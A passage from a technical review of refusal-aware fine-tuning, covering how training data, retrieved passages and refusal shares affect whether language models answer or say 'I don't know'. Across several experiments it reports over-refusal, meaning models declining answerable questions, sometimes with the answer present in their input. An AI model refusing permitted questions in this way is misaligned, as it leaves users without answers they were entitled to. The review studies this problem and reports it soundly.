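This complicates the static conflict account, because borderline known examples made the model answer more, not refuse more. The loss formula above suggests that this happens because these examples lower q among questions the model cannot easily distinguish. Without them, nearly all the training examples for such questions are refusals.

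An and colleagues had more success removing ambiguous examples from both the known and unknown groups. They kept only the quarter of examples farthest from their probe's dividing line between the two. Their combined score for good answers and good refusals was higher than R-Tuning's in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.8 points.

Conflicts inside the training data cannot explain all over-refusal. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used R-Tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It declined 87.8% of them, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 52.6%. The training data contained no multiple-choice questions, so the models may have learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of question.

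### Errors that look like knowledge

Models also over-answer for a reason that better selection of examples may not remove. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors by whether they draw on what the model has learned about the subject. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an associated error, because it builds on a real link between Obama and the city. An error is unassociated if the model knows nothing about the subject, as when it names Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston.

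They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers also fall below it.

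Associated errors are more common for famous people. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among the least popular, the shares were 5%, 1% and 94%.

Cheang and colleagues then trained the model in two separate settings, to refuse on 1,000 unassociated errors in one and on 1,000 associated errors in the other. Both also included 1,000 correct answers, which kept their original targets. The tests used 200 new examples of each kind.

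- **Trained on unassociated errors**, the model declined 82% of unassociated errors, 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly.
- **Trained on associated errors**, it declined 33% of associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

The 82% and 33% that the paper compares therefore come from different training runs. In the run on unassociated errors, the model was no more likely to decline an associated error than a fact it knew.

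When the model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers build up information about that person, its middle layers pass this information to the end of the prompt, and its upper layers turn it into an answer. Associated errors go through the same steps. Their internal states overlap with those of correct answers and differ widely from one another, so they share no distinct pattern that the model could learn to refuse. Unassociated errors occur when the model has little information about the person, and its internal state then depends mostly on the wording of the prompt. These errors therefore have similar internal states, and learning to refuse some of them leads the model to refuse the rest too.

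The evidence covers four kinds of facts about people, though Cheang and colleagues saw similar patterns in Mistral 7B. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a related cause under tighter control. They invented 20,000 people and varied how strongly surnames predicted attributes such as birthplace, then trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on half of them. As the link grew stronger, refusal training became less effective on unfamiliar people, and the larger models did no better. Answering can be reasonable here, because if the surname gives the right birthplace 90% of the time, a guess is usually correct, but the model has no way to recognise the 10% of cases where the guess is wrong.

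### The limit of a model's own confidence

If a model is as confident in its associated errors as in its correct answers, a confidence threshold removes both at the same rate. Cheang and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Llama. It gave a random correct answer a higher probability than a random unassociated error 86% of the time, but a higher probability than a random associated error only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

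By their counts, if Llama declined every unassociated error and answered everything else, it would give 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 wrong ones, a hallucination rate of 28.6%. A stricter confidence threshold would then remove correct and wrong answers in equal proportion, leaving the rate unchanged. The exact figure depends on the questions, and it is not an absolute limit, because a probe of the model's internal state separated associated errors from correct answers 69% of the time, compared with 93% for unassociated errors.

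Accurate labels don't remove the limit either. Cheang and colleagues trained a model on correctly labeled examples, but it could not apply what it had learned to new associated errors. This may be why label-based and confidence-based training did about equally well in Asaria and colleagues' experiment, where most of the remaining wrong answers were also confident. To catch such errors, a system needs information from outside the model, such as a retrieved document.

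### Setting the refusal rate after training

Ordinary refusal-aware tuning fixes the refusal rate during training. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) make the rate adjustable afterwards. They add two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for refusals and one for answers, and train the model to begin every reply with the matching token. In use, the model refuses if the probability of the refusal token exceeds a threshold T, so lowering T gives more refusals without further training.

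They trained Llama 3 8B on general conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble questions the model should refuse but which it should answer. The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Even without a threshold, adding the token to the training data raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.918 to 0.940 and cut wrongful refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%. Setting the threshold, T, to 0.1 raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%.

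Using a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two of these tokens raised correct refusals from about 85% to 90% for one kind and 94% for the other, while wrongful refusals barely changed (11.6% against 11.9%).

The token does not fully determine the reply, since the model still refused in 46 of 323 cases after the token for answering. The token probabilities are also imperfectly calibrated. The predicted refusal rate differed from the actual rate by an average of 27 percentage points, or 23 after a simple correction.

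These refusals mostly concern unsafe, incomplete or otherwise unsuitable requests, which is the main limit on what they show about factual questions. A model can often recognise such requests from their wording, but it cannot tell as easily from the wording whether it knows a fact. Still, the experiments show that refusals can spread to factual questions. After training on 2,000 refusals of questions about dates or recent events, the model declined about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of contrast examples prevented this. The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching models to refuse unsafe requests before teaching them to refuse unknown questions substantially reduced their factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved it.

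Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) tested a special token directly on factual knowledge in *I Don't Know*. They trained Mistral 7B further on a billion tokens of ordinary text. Wherever the model's top prediction for the next token was wrong, they moved part of the target probability to the special token, using the same formula as SEAL. On TriviaQA, the hallucination rate fell from 48.0% to 27.5% with no loss of accuracy. On PopQA, it fell from 64.5% to 21.9%, but accuracy fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. A plain confidence threshold on the original model gave almost the same accuracy on PopQA, with a hallucination rate of 35.4%. In models with 70 and 160 million parameters, the method made accuracy collapse.

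## What changes when the training questions come with passages?

With a supporting passage in the input, the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it, so fine-tuning mostly trains reading. The loss formula stays the same, but the gradient is smaller when the passage makes the answer more likely. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. If an unfamiliar answer has a probability of 0.001 without a passage and 0.9 with one, the gradient is −0.999 without the passage and −0.1 with it, about a tenth the size. Training on unfamiliar facts should therefore do less damage to facts the model already knows when a passage supplies the new ones, although this is an inference from the formula, not a measured result.

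A distractor passage removes this advantage. If the target is the real answer and the model doesn't know it, the example rewards guessing, as a closed-book pair with an unknown fact does. If the target is "I don't know", the model may learn to decline when the passages lack the answer, or it may learn the wrong cue and decline unfamiliar questions whatever the passages contain.

### Four combinations

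The right response depends on whether the model knows the fact and whether the passages contain it:

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages don't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | Answer | Answer from memory |
| Model doesn't know the fact | Answer from the passages | Say "I don't know" |

Closed-book refusal training teaches a model when to decline questions that come without a passage. If the model applies the same rule to questions that come with one, it will decline unfamiliar questions even when the passage contains the answer.

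The correct behavior in the top right cell depends on what the system is for. A bank may want every answer to come from one of its documents, in which case the model should decline even if it could answer from memory. *DeclineCraft*, which asks about the video game Minecraft, lets models answer from memory but also tested the stricter rule. Six open-weight models told to answer only from a single retrieved passage declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable ones. Many of the extra refusals were correct under the stricter rule, because only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage they were written from.

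The bottom right cell is hard because a distractor can make a wrong answer look supported. One *DeclineCraft* question is how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The game's makers added the item after the date of the wiki pages that the models could search, and those pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. The correct number is 4, but Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore give 0 points. *DeclineCraft* counts such a reply as a failure, since a missing page doesn't show that the item doesn't exist.

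Untrained models still declined more unanswerable questions when given passages. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average share properly declined rose from 17.1% without passages to 56.4% with five. For Gemma 3 4B it rose from 25.7% to 56.7%. When the models could retrieve more passages, the average fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Extra passages probably give a model more material for a plausible wrong answer. In one case, a model declined to describe an unfamiliar creature called the Sulfur Cube, then retrieved a page about the Magma Cube and treated the two as the same.

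The four combinations leave out passages that contradict the model's memory. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) summarises mixed findings on such passages. In early experiments, which only swapped one name for another in a passage, models tended to answer from memory. Later work found that large models readily followed a contradictory passage if it was coherent and convincing.

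### Five kinds of training, three kinds of test

The most direct comparison of closed-book and open-book training used Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers fine-tuned the model in five ways on the same questions:

- **R-Tuning:** no passages, with "I don't know" as the target for questions the model couldn't answer.
- **Distractors:** only irrelevant passages, with the real answer as the target if the model knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't.
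- **Supporting:** only passages with the answer, and the real answer as the target every time.
- **Both kinds:** supporting and distractor passages together, again with the real answer every time.
- **Mixture:** the examples from "distractors" and "both kinds" combined.

They tested every version without passages, with ten distractor passages, and with one supporting passage among nine distractors. The table gives overall quality, which counts both correct answers and proper refusals.

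| Training | No passage | Ten distractors | One supporting, nine distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 45.7% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Distractors | 48.7% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| Supporting | 44.3% | 40.0% | 82.7% |
| Both kinds | 44.0% | 43.0% | 82.0% |
| Mixture | 42.3% | 46.0% | 82.7% |

The ranking turns almost upside down between the last two columns. The number of replies of each kind explains why. The published rates fit a test of 300 questions, of which the model counted as knowing 152, and from them one can work out how many replies were correct, wrong and declined:

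| Training (correct / wrong / declined) | No passage | Ten distractors | One supporting, nine distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 / 172 / 8 | 32 / 159 / 109 | 259 / 41 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 96 / 147 / 57 | 25 / 60 / 215 | 238 / 41 / 21 |
| Distractors | 121 / 148 / 31 | 100 / 73 / 127 | 193 / 38 / 69 |
| Supporting | 133 / 167 / 0 | 120 / 180 / 0 | 248 / 52 / 0 |
| Both kinds | 132 / 168 / 0 | 129 / 171 / 0 | 246 / 54 / 0 |
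| Mixture | 122 / 173 / 5 | 123 / 159 / 18 | 248 / 52 / 0 |

Adding ten irrelevant passages to the input reduced the untrained model's correct answers from 120 to 32. The questions were the same, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the drop. With the passages, the model mostly gave wrong answers or declined, and its over-refusal rate was 35.5%.

R-Tuning raised overall quality in this test from 29.0% to 45.7%, but correct answers fell from 32 to 25. The whole gain came from refusals, which were close to random. Of the 215 questions the model declined, 112 (52%) were ones it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 49% expected from random refusals. Over-refusal rose to 67.8%. A model that declined every question would have scored 49.3% on overall quality, higher than the R-Tuned model.

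Only training on distractors did better than that. It restored most of the lost answers, with 100 correct, and 68% of its refusals were on questions the model could not answer correctly. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, this is also the only version with a positive score in the test with ten distractors.

The version trained on supporting passages never declined. With ten distractors, it gave as many correct answers as the untrained model gave with no passages, even though it had seen no distractors in training. Perhaps learning to answer every question stopped it from treating unhelpful passages as a reason to decline. Its overall quality was below the R-Tuned model's (40.0% against 45.7%) only because the score credits refusals. The passage-trained version gave nearly five times as many correct answers as the R-Tuned model and three times as many wrong ones,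 and it would score higher under any penalty below about 0.8 points per wrong answer.

Refusing to answer helped little when a supporting passage was present. R-Tuning replaced 21 correct answers with refusals, with no net reduction in wrong answers. Distractor training reduced correct answers by 66 and wrong answers by three. The distractor-trained model's score of 78.7% is also too high, because it includes credit for 43 refusals on questions that the model couldn't answer from memory, even though the passages contained the answers. The model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly.

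The untrained model led the three versions that never declined in this test by only 11 to 13 questions out of 300, which could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between the untrained model and the distractor-trained version.

### What carries over from one format to the other

R-Tuning taught the model to recognize, to some extent, which questions it couldn't answer from memory. Without passages, 72% of its refusals fell on questions it didn't know, well above the 49% expected from random refusals. With distractor passages, that figure dropped to 52% and the number of refusals almost quadrupled. The model still declined questions in the new format, but without the ability to pick the right ones. The researchers also found that irrelevant passages made the model's confidence a poor guide to whether it was right, which may explain why a refusal rule learned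 from closed-book confidence didn't transfer.

Transfer from training with passages to testing without them went better. Without passages, the distractor-trained model gave 24 fewer wrong answers than the untrained one and no fewer correct ones, and 25 of its 31 refusals were proper. R-Tuning removed about as many wrong answers but also 24 correct ones. Training with irrelevant passages beat closed-book training on the closed-book test, but this result rests on only 300 questions and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

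What distractor training did not teach was reading. Its examples rewarded the model for answering from memory or declining, and never for taking an answer from a passage. The effect shows in questions that the model couldn't answer from memory:

| Training | Answered correctly, ten supporting passages | Answered correctly, one supporting and nine distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 73.8% |
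| R-Tuning | 75.0% | 68.2% |
| Distractors | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| Supporting | 82.4% | 72.3% |
| Both kinds | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Mixture | 77.0% | 70.3% |

The distractor-trained model could still use passages when all ten contained the answer. It did much worse when only one did, probably because the other nine looked like the passages it had learned to associate with "I don't know". Training on supporting passages helped when every passage was relevant, but not when the model had to find the only relevant one.

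Training on the mixture ended nearly all refusals, even though the mixture covers unknown questions both with and without a supporting passage. With ten distractors, the model declined 18 questions and answered 159 wrongly. Part of the reason may be that the data contains too few refusals. If about half of the training questions were unknown, as in the test, about a quarter of the mixture's targets were "I don't know". But *FinRAG-12B* (2026), about a model for banking questions, found its best balance at 22% unanswerable examples, so a quarter isn't obviously too few. The rule may also be harder to learn, because the model has to judge both whether it knows the fact and whether a passage contains it, and decline only if neither is true.

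*DeclineCraft* includes another test of transfer from closed-book training. Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to decline through reinforcement learning without passages. Tested with passages, it properly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it came from. Most of this gain came from Abstain-R1's different prompt template, which raised the original model's rate to 75.7% without any training. Training added another 12 points, while the share of answerable questions attempted fell from 75.9% to 73.1%.

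### When the passages alone decide

Training becomes simpler if the model's memory doesn't count and it should answer only when the passages contain enough evidence. The label then depends on something visible in the input. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA under this rule. They used 2,400 questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and paired each with four sets of passages:

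| Level | Passages | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated or only loosely related | Decline |
| 1 | Some of the needed facts, such as the director's name | Decline |
| 2 | Just enough to answer | Real answer |
| 3 | Enough to answer, plus extra material | Real answer |

Because the question stays the same, the model can't learn to decline it by recognising the topic or name, so it has to base that decision on what the passages add.

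For each level i, the score sᵢ is the log-probability of the start of the answer minus the log-probability of the abstention token. A positive score means that the model leans towards answering. Besides the usual loss on the targets, Sato and colleagues add several terms, the most important of which is

L_flip = max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂)

where m is a margin. The loss is zero only if the score is at or below −m with partial evidence and at or above m with sufficient evidence. For example, with a margin of 1, scores of −0.4 at level 1 and 2 at level 2 give a loss of 0.6. The model already leans the right way at both levels, but training still pushes the first score down because it is too close to zero.

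Sato and colleagues compared this method with three others on the same questions. In the first three columns, "declined" and "answered" refer to the sign of the score. The last column covers separate questions with insufficient passages.

| Training | Declined at levels 0 and 1 | Answered at level 2 | First answered at level 2 | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (levels 2 and 3) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 77.8% |
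| "Sure" or "unsure" labels, after R-Tuning | 90.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 16.3% |
| Rejection token, after SEAL | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.1% | 10.1% |
| Sato and colleagues' method | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 9.5% |

Training on answers alone had the same effect as in the larger Qwen model. The model learned to answer every question, whether or not the passage contained the evidence.

The version modelled on R-Tuning failed in the opposite way. It declined when evidence was missing, but often still declined once the evidence was complete. It had trained on all four levels, so poor transfer doesn't explain the failure. Sato and colleagues conclude that a separate judgement of "sure" or "unsure" is too coarse to track a small change in the passages. However, it declined 24.7% of ordinary answerable questions, hardly more than the two stronger methods (23.4% and 23.6%).

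Those two methods are too close to rank, especially as Sato and colleagues ran the main training only once. The rejection-token version, which has no loss term for the step from partial to sufficient evidence, did nearly as well on the last two measures and better at level 2. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from showing the model the same question with sufficient and insufficient passages, and relatively little from the extra loss terms. But with all three methods, the model declined about a quarter of the answerable questions.

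A model trained to answer only from passages can do badly when tested under a different rule. Trust-Align's two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned from preferences to answer only from retrieved documents. On *DeclineCraft*, the smaller one properly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before this training, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and the larger one attempted 42.7%. The original version of the smaller model had scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that the trained version declined, so many refusals replaced usable answers.

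The stricter rule justifies few of these refusals. The smaller model declined 56% of the answerable questions, although the search system had found the passage behind the question for 91% of them, so the model must often have declined with the answer in its input. When it did answer, its accuracy was 52.2%, about the same as the 50.3% before training, so the extra caution did not clearly improve its answers.

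### Passages with false information

Unlike a distractor, which lacks the answer, a false passage supplies a wrong one. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to ignore false passages. Each of their 1,653 examples has a question, a true passage, a plausible but invented one, and an answer based only on the true one. The topics come from legal documents, scientific papers, news and technical reports. They prompted the model to use only the information provided.

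The aim is for the model to answer as if the false passage were absent:

p(answer | question, true passage, false passage) ≈ p(answer | question, true passage)

The training loss, however, is the ordinary one. It rewards the right answer but does not specify how the model should tell the passages apart. Lee and colleagues hope the model will learn to notice clues that people find obvious, such as an old date or a company with a similar name.

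After 20 training steps, about one pass through the data, accuracy on the held-out examples rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, as judged by GPT-4o. Wrong answers fell from 38 to three on a test set of about 165 questions. Ratings of helpfulness and depth did not fall. Lee and colleagues also marked the passages with XML tags to make the boundaries clearer. That version reached 97.0%, or two fewer correct answers, so the tags made no demonstrable difference.

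In the Qwen2.5 7B experiment, training on both kinds of passages brought no such gain when the test included a supporting passage, and correct answers fell slightly, from 259 to 246. But the tasks differ. A false passage offers a specific wrong answer, and Llama initially gave that answer often enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. The training and test examples in Lee and colleagues' experiment also come from the same collection, so the model may have learned to recognise features of the invented texts, such as their style, which would not help against a genuine but outdated document.

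The test always included the true passage, and the training data had no "I don't know" targets, so the results don't show what the model would do if retrieval returned only the false passage. The Qwen experiment gives reason for concern, because the version trained on both kinds of passages, always with an answer as the target, never declined to answer in any of the three tests.

### Checking memory and passages separately

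Another method sorts training questions into four groups, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it, and builds different training pairs for each group. It uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply instead of from single targets. The aim is for the model to say "I don't know" only when neither its memory nor the passages contain the answer. Its developers report a good balance between accuracy and abstention on three tests.

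Sorting the data this way requires two judgements per question, and either can be wrong, because a lucky guess can make an unknown fact look known and a passage can mention the correct answer without supporting it. The finished model has to make the same two judgements without labels, and the mixture in the Qwen experiment seems to have failed at this step.

The researchers behind that experiment therefore also tried making part of the decision outside the model. In the simpler version, the system withholds an answer if the model's confidence is below a threshold. In the fuller one, it first estimates whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages help, and lets the model fall back on its memory when they don't. These are the results with ten distractors:

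| Training | Overall quality, no threshold | With threshold | With threshold and knowledge check | Over-refusal, with threshold | Over-refusal, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 77.0% | 28.2% |
| Distractors | 62.0% | 67.3% | 72.9% | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Supporting | 40.0% | 68.3% | 69.7% | 24.3% | 10.6% |

The threshold made the biggest difference to the model trained on supporting passages. Fine-tuning had eliminated that model's own refusals, but its confidence still separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones. With the threshold, it did about as well as the distractor-trained model and refused far fewer questions it could answer correctly.

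The knowledge check helped the other two models more. With a threshold alone, the untrained model declined 77% of the questions it could answer correctly, because distractors lowered its confidence in correct answers too. Letting it answer without using the passages reduced that to 28.2%. Even then, its overall quality was 52.3%, only three points above a model that declined everything, so the check worked much better with fine-tuning than as a replacement for it.

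## How many "I don't know" examples should the data contain?

A model fine-tuned with too few "I don't know" targets answers nearly everything, while too many make it decline questions it could have answered. Recommended shares range from about a fifth of the data to the four fifths used in CRaFT, but in one experiment even 1% was far too much. Much of this disagreement disappears if one measures the share of refusals among questions the model processes similarly, rather than across the whole dataset.

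### A sweep on banking questions

*FinRAG-12B* most directly tests what share of the training data should be refusal examples. Its developers used LoRA to fine-tune the instruct version of Gemma 3 12B to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved passages. Each refusal example paired a real question with passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. The developers varied the share of these examples from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. A share of 22% gave the best balance between avoiding unsupported answers and answering answerable questions. Above 26%, the model declined far more answerable questions.

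The paper reports no scores for the individual steps, so 22% may have been only slightly better than 20% or 24%. The test set had just 258 questions, from three financial institutions. The 22% figure is also ambiguous. It is the ratio of refusals to all other examples, while refusals make up 18% of the final data (17,795 of 98,648 examples). Training had two stages, and all the refusals were in the second, where they made up 46% of the data.

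The order of training mattered at least as much as the share of "I don't know" examples. When all the data was mixed in a single stage, the model declined 46.5% of the test questions, compared with 13.2% after two stages. But the answers from the mixed run were also much worse (3.28 against 5.91 on a ten-point scale), so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

Even with the best share of "I don't know" examples, the final model answered at least 16 unanswerable questions. In the mixed run, about 47 refusals (39%) were correct, so at least 47 of the 258 questions had no answer in the passages, but the final model declined only 31 questions in total. The main accuracy measure, an F1 score, doesn't show these errors because it covers only answerable questions. By that measure, the untrained Gemma model was better than the final one (0.964 against 0.936).

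*Drawing the Line* (2024) reports a similar optimum for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model's combined score for accuracy and refusals was highest when 75% of the 11,000 training examples were questions it could answer. Two similar results from such different tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and a third experiment with nearly the same share had the opposite effect.

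### When 20% is too little

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on 2,000 questions with passages. They tried three mixtures of training data: one kept all the real answers, one replaced a random 20% of them with "I don't know", and one replaced the same number, but only where the passages were insufficient to answer the question. They did this separately for MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two sets of questions that require several facts.

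| Training (correct / wrong / declined) | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None, tested without passages | 6.6% / 63.6% / 29.8% | 32.0% / 60.4% / 7.6% |
| None | 28.8% / 59.4% / 11.8% | 46.6% / 44.2% / 9.2% |
| Real answers only | 31.4% / 68.6% / 0% | 43.4% / 56.6% / 0% |
| 20% refusals, random | 23.0% / 75.8% / 1.2% | 41.6% / 57.6% / 0.8% |
| 20% refusals, insufficient passages | 23.0% / 74.8% / 2.2% | 41.2% / 56.8% / 2.0% |

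Joren and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models were correct more often in many cases but still hallucinated more than they abstained. The gain in correct answers is mostly over the model before fine-tuning, when it had no passages. When that model also had passages, only one of the six fine-tuned versions answered correctly more often. Fine-tuning on the mixtures with refusals made the model decline to answer less often than before.

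The static conflict between similar questions with different targets may explain this, because under greedy decoding the model gives all of them the more common response. With 20% random refusals, that response is always an answer. In the third mixture, insufficient passages are a cue to decline, but the targets don't follow it consistently. About 56% of the 2,000 HotpotQA questions (roughly 1,120) had insufficient passages, and only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the target, so the model still learned to answer nearly two thirds of the questions it should have declined.

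Sato and colleagues used the same cue consistently by making refusal the target for every insufficient set of passages, so half of the 9,600 question-and-passage combinations were refusals. Models trained with two of their methods usually declined when evidence was missing and answered when it was sufficient. Models trained with "sure" and "unsure" labels often declined even when the evidence was sufficient, so a consistent cue does not prevent unnecessary refusals by itself.

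Joren and colleagues' procedure may also have hidden some effect of the "I don't know" examples. Training was unstable, and they kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which favours checkpoints that rarely decline to answer.

### When 1% is too much

A very small share can have a large effect if the cue is easy to learn. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 51,760 ordinary instructions plus multiple-choice questions from a social-bias test, for which the correct answer was always an option such as "unknown". He then tested the model on 2,376 science questions, with and without an extra option, "Cannot be determined", that was never correct.

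| Refusals in the data | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with the option | Chose the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76% | 73% | 14.0% |
| None | 76% | 76% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 77% | 34% | 63.0% |
| 2% | 68% | 13% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 76% | 15% | 84.8% |
| 7% | 75% | 4% | 95.4% |

The model had learned to pick the abstention option whenever there was one. It still did well on science questions without that option, so it had retained its science knowledge. Refusals were only 1% of the data, but they probably made up close to 100% of the training examples that offered an abstention option.

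In another run, Rath paired each refusal with a nearly identical question that had a real answer. With these pairs at 5% of the data, the model chose the "I don't know" option on 36.4% of the science questions, compared with 84.8% without them. Pairing didn't help when the other training answers came from a larger model, and the model then chose the option 98.6% of the time. Varying the answer format worked better. On a harder set of science questions, a model trained on pairs in mixed formats chose the option 4.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the untrained model.

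Choosing a listed option is easier than writing "I don't know" unprompted, so these percentages don't apply to open questions. But training on a small number of written refusals can also make a model decline other questions. Llama 3 8B declined more TriviaQA questions after Jain and colleagues added 200 refusals about dates and recent events, less than half a percent of the data, to the Alpaca instructions.

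Adding contrast examples is an alternative to removing refusals. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, adding only about one contrast example for every ten refusals cut wrongful refusals from 31.8% to 18.2%.

### Random refusals against better-chosen ones

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. They first ran SFT on two copies of Granite 3.3 2B, an instruct model from IBM, using medical exam questions. For one copy, the target was "I don't know" for a random 30% of the questions. For the other, they followed R-Tuning and used "I don't know" for the questions the model had answered wrongly. The model had got more than half of the questions wrong, so about 60% of the targets were refusals.

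In the reinforcement learning that followed, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost one point, and declining lost a quarter or half a point.

| Test | Preparation | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No SFT | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| | 30% random refusals | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| | About 60% error-based refusals | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| Medical questions | No SFT | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
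| | 30% random refusals | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| | About 60% error-based refusals | 47% | 45% | 8% |

On mathematics, the copy with random refusals gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Jha and colleagues explain that the other copy declined so often after SFT that reinforcement learning could not undo this. A model that mostly declines produces few correct answers for the training to reinforce.

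Choosing the "I don't know" examples more carefully also helps less when reinforcement learning follows SFT than in SFT alone. Reinforcement learning can teach the model which questions to decline, if the model sometimes declines. Without SFT, Granite never declined mathematics questions, so the reward for declining had no effect. Random "I don't know" examples are enough to make the model decline more often, and when they make up 30% of the data, the model is still more likely to answer than to decline.

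The medical results don't fit this account as well. The copy with error-based refusals gave more correct answers than the other copy and ended up declining only 8% of the medical questions, so the later training did undo most of its caution. With only about 100 test questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. The experiment also changed the share of refusals and the way of choosing them at the same time. A fairer test would use error-based refusals at 30%, and Jha and colleagues suggest limiting them to 20–30%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) found that R-Tuning led to very high refusal rates even on answerable questions, which gives some support to the concern about error-based labels.

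On mathematics, neither kind of SFT improved the score unless wrong answers were penalized heavily. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model without SFT scores 0.32, the one trained with random refusals 0.09 and the one trained with error-based refusals −0.12. The model trained with random refusals overtakes the one without SFT only when the penalty reaches about 3.9 points. At that penalty, both score well below 0, the score they would get by declining every question.

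### Choosing the share from the cost of an error

Whether a model should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much a wrong answer costs. By the same arithmetic as for tests that penalise wrong answers, if an error costs t times what a correct answer earns, answering beats declining only when the probability p of being correct satisfies

p > t / (1 + t)

With t at 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

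The same threshold can also set the training targets. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions ten times. It is right nine or ten times on 300 of them, six times on 200, and at most twice on the other 500. With t at 1, the threshold is 50%, so the last 500 questions get "I don't know" as their target. Raising t to 3 puts the threshold above 60%, so the 200 questions the model got right six times also get that target, and the share of "I don't know" targets rises from 50% to 70%. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) found that models trained with a higher threshold for treating a question as known declined to answer more often.

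R-Tuning sets no such threshold, but its labels imply one. Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart and answers correctly with probability p. A share 1 − p of them will have "I don't know" as the target. Under greedy decoding, the model then declines the whole group when p is below 50%, which is the right rule for t = 1. If each refusal counts w times in training, the model declines when w(1 − p) > p, or

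p < w / (1 + w)

so the weight w plays the role of t. Repeating each refusal three times would suit a cost of 3, and dropping half of them would suit a cost of 0.5.

This calculation is idealised and untested. It assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data and chooses only between one answer and a refusal. If the model spreads its probability over several possible answers, "I don't know" can be the most likely output even with a smaller share of the training examples. The calculation does show that changing this share moves the point at which the model declines to answer, but doesn't make it better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

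A share that suits one model can therefore be wrong for another. Before fine-tuning, Asaria and colleagues' models hallucinated at very different rates on the same questions, so labelling each model's errors "I don't know" would produce very different numbers of refusals. The right share also depends on how often a model already declines to answer, which varies widely among released models. When refusals made up about a fifth of the training data, Gemma's refusal rate rose from 4.3% to 12.0% on banking questions, while Mistral's fell from 11.8% to 1–2% on MuSiQue.

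Whether wrong answers or false refusals do more harm depends on how the model is used. *slm125m-live-sft · cautious* is the model card of a 125-million-parameter model that answers questions from passages. Extra training data with many unanswerable questions cut the model's wrong answers to such questions from 85.0% to 19.3% but raised its false refusals from 17.2% to 55.1%. That trade could be worth making for legal questions but not for trivia.

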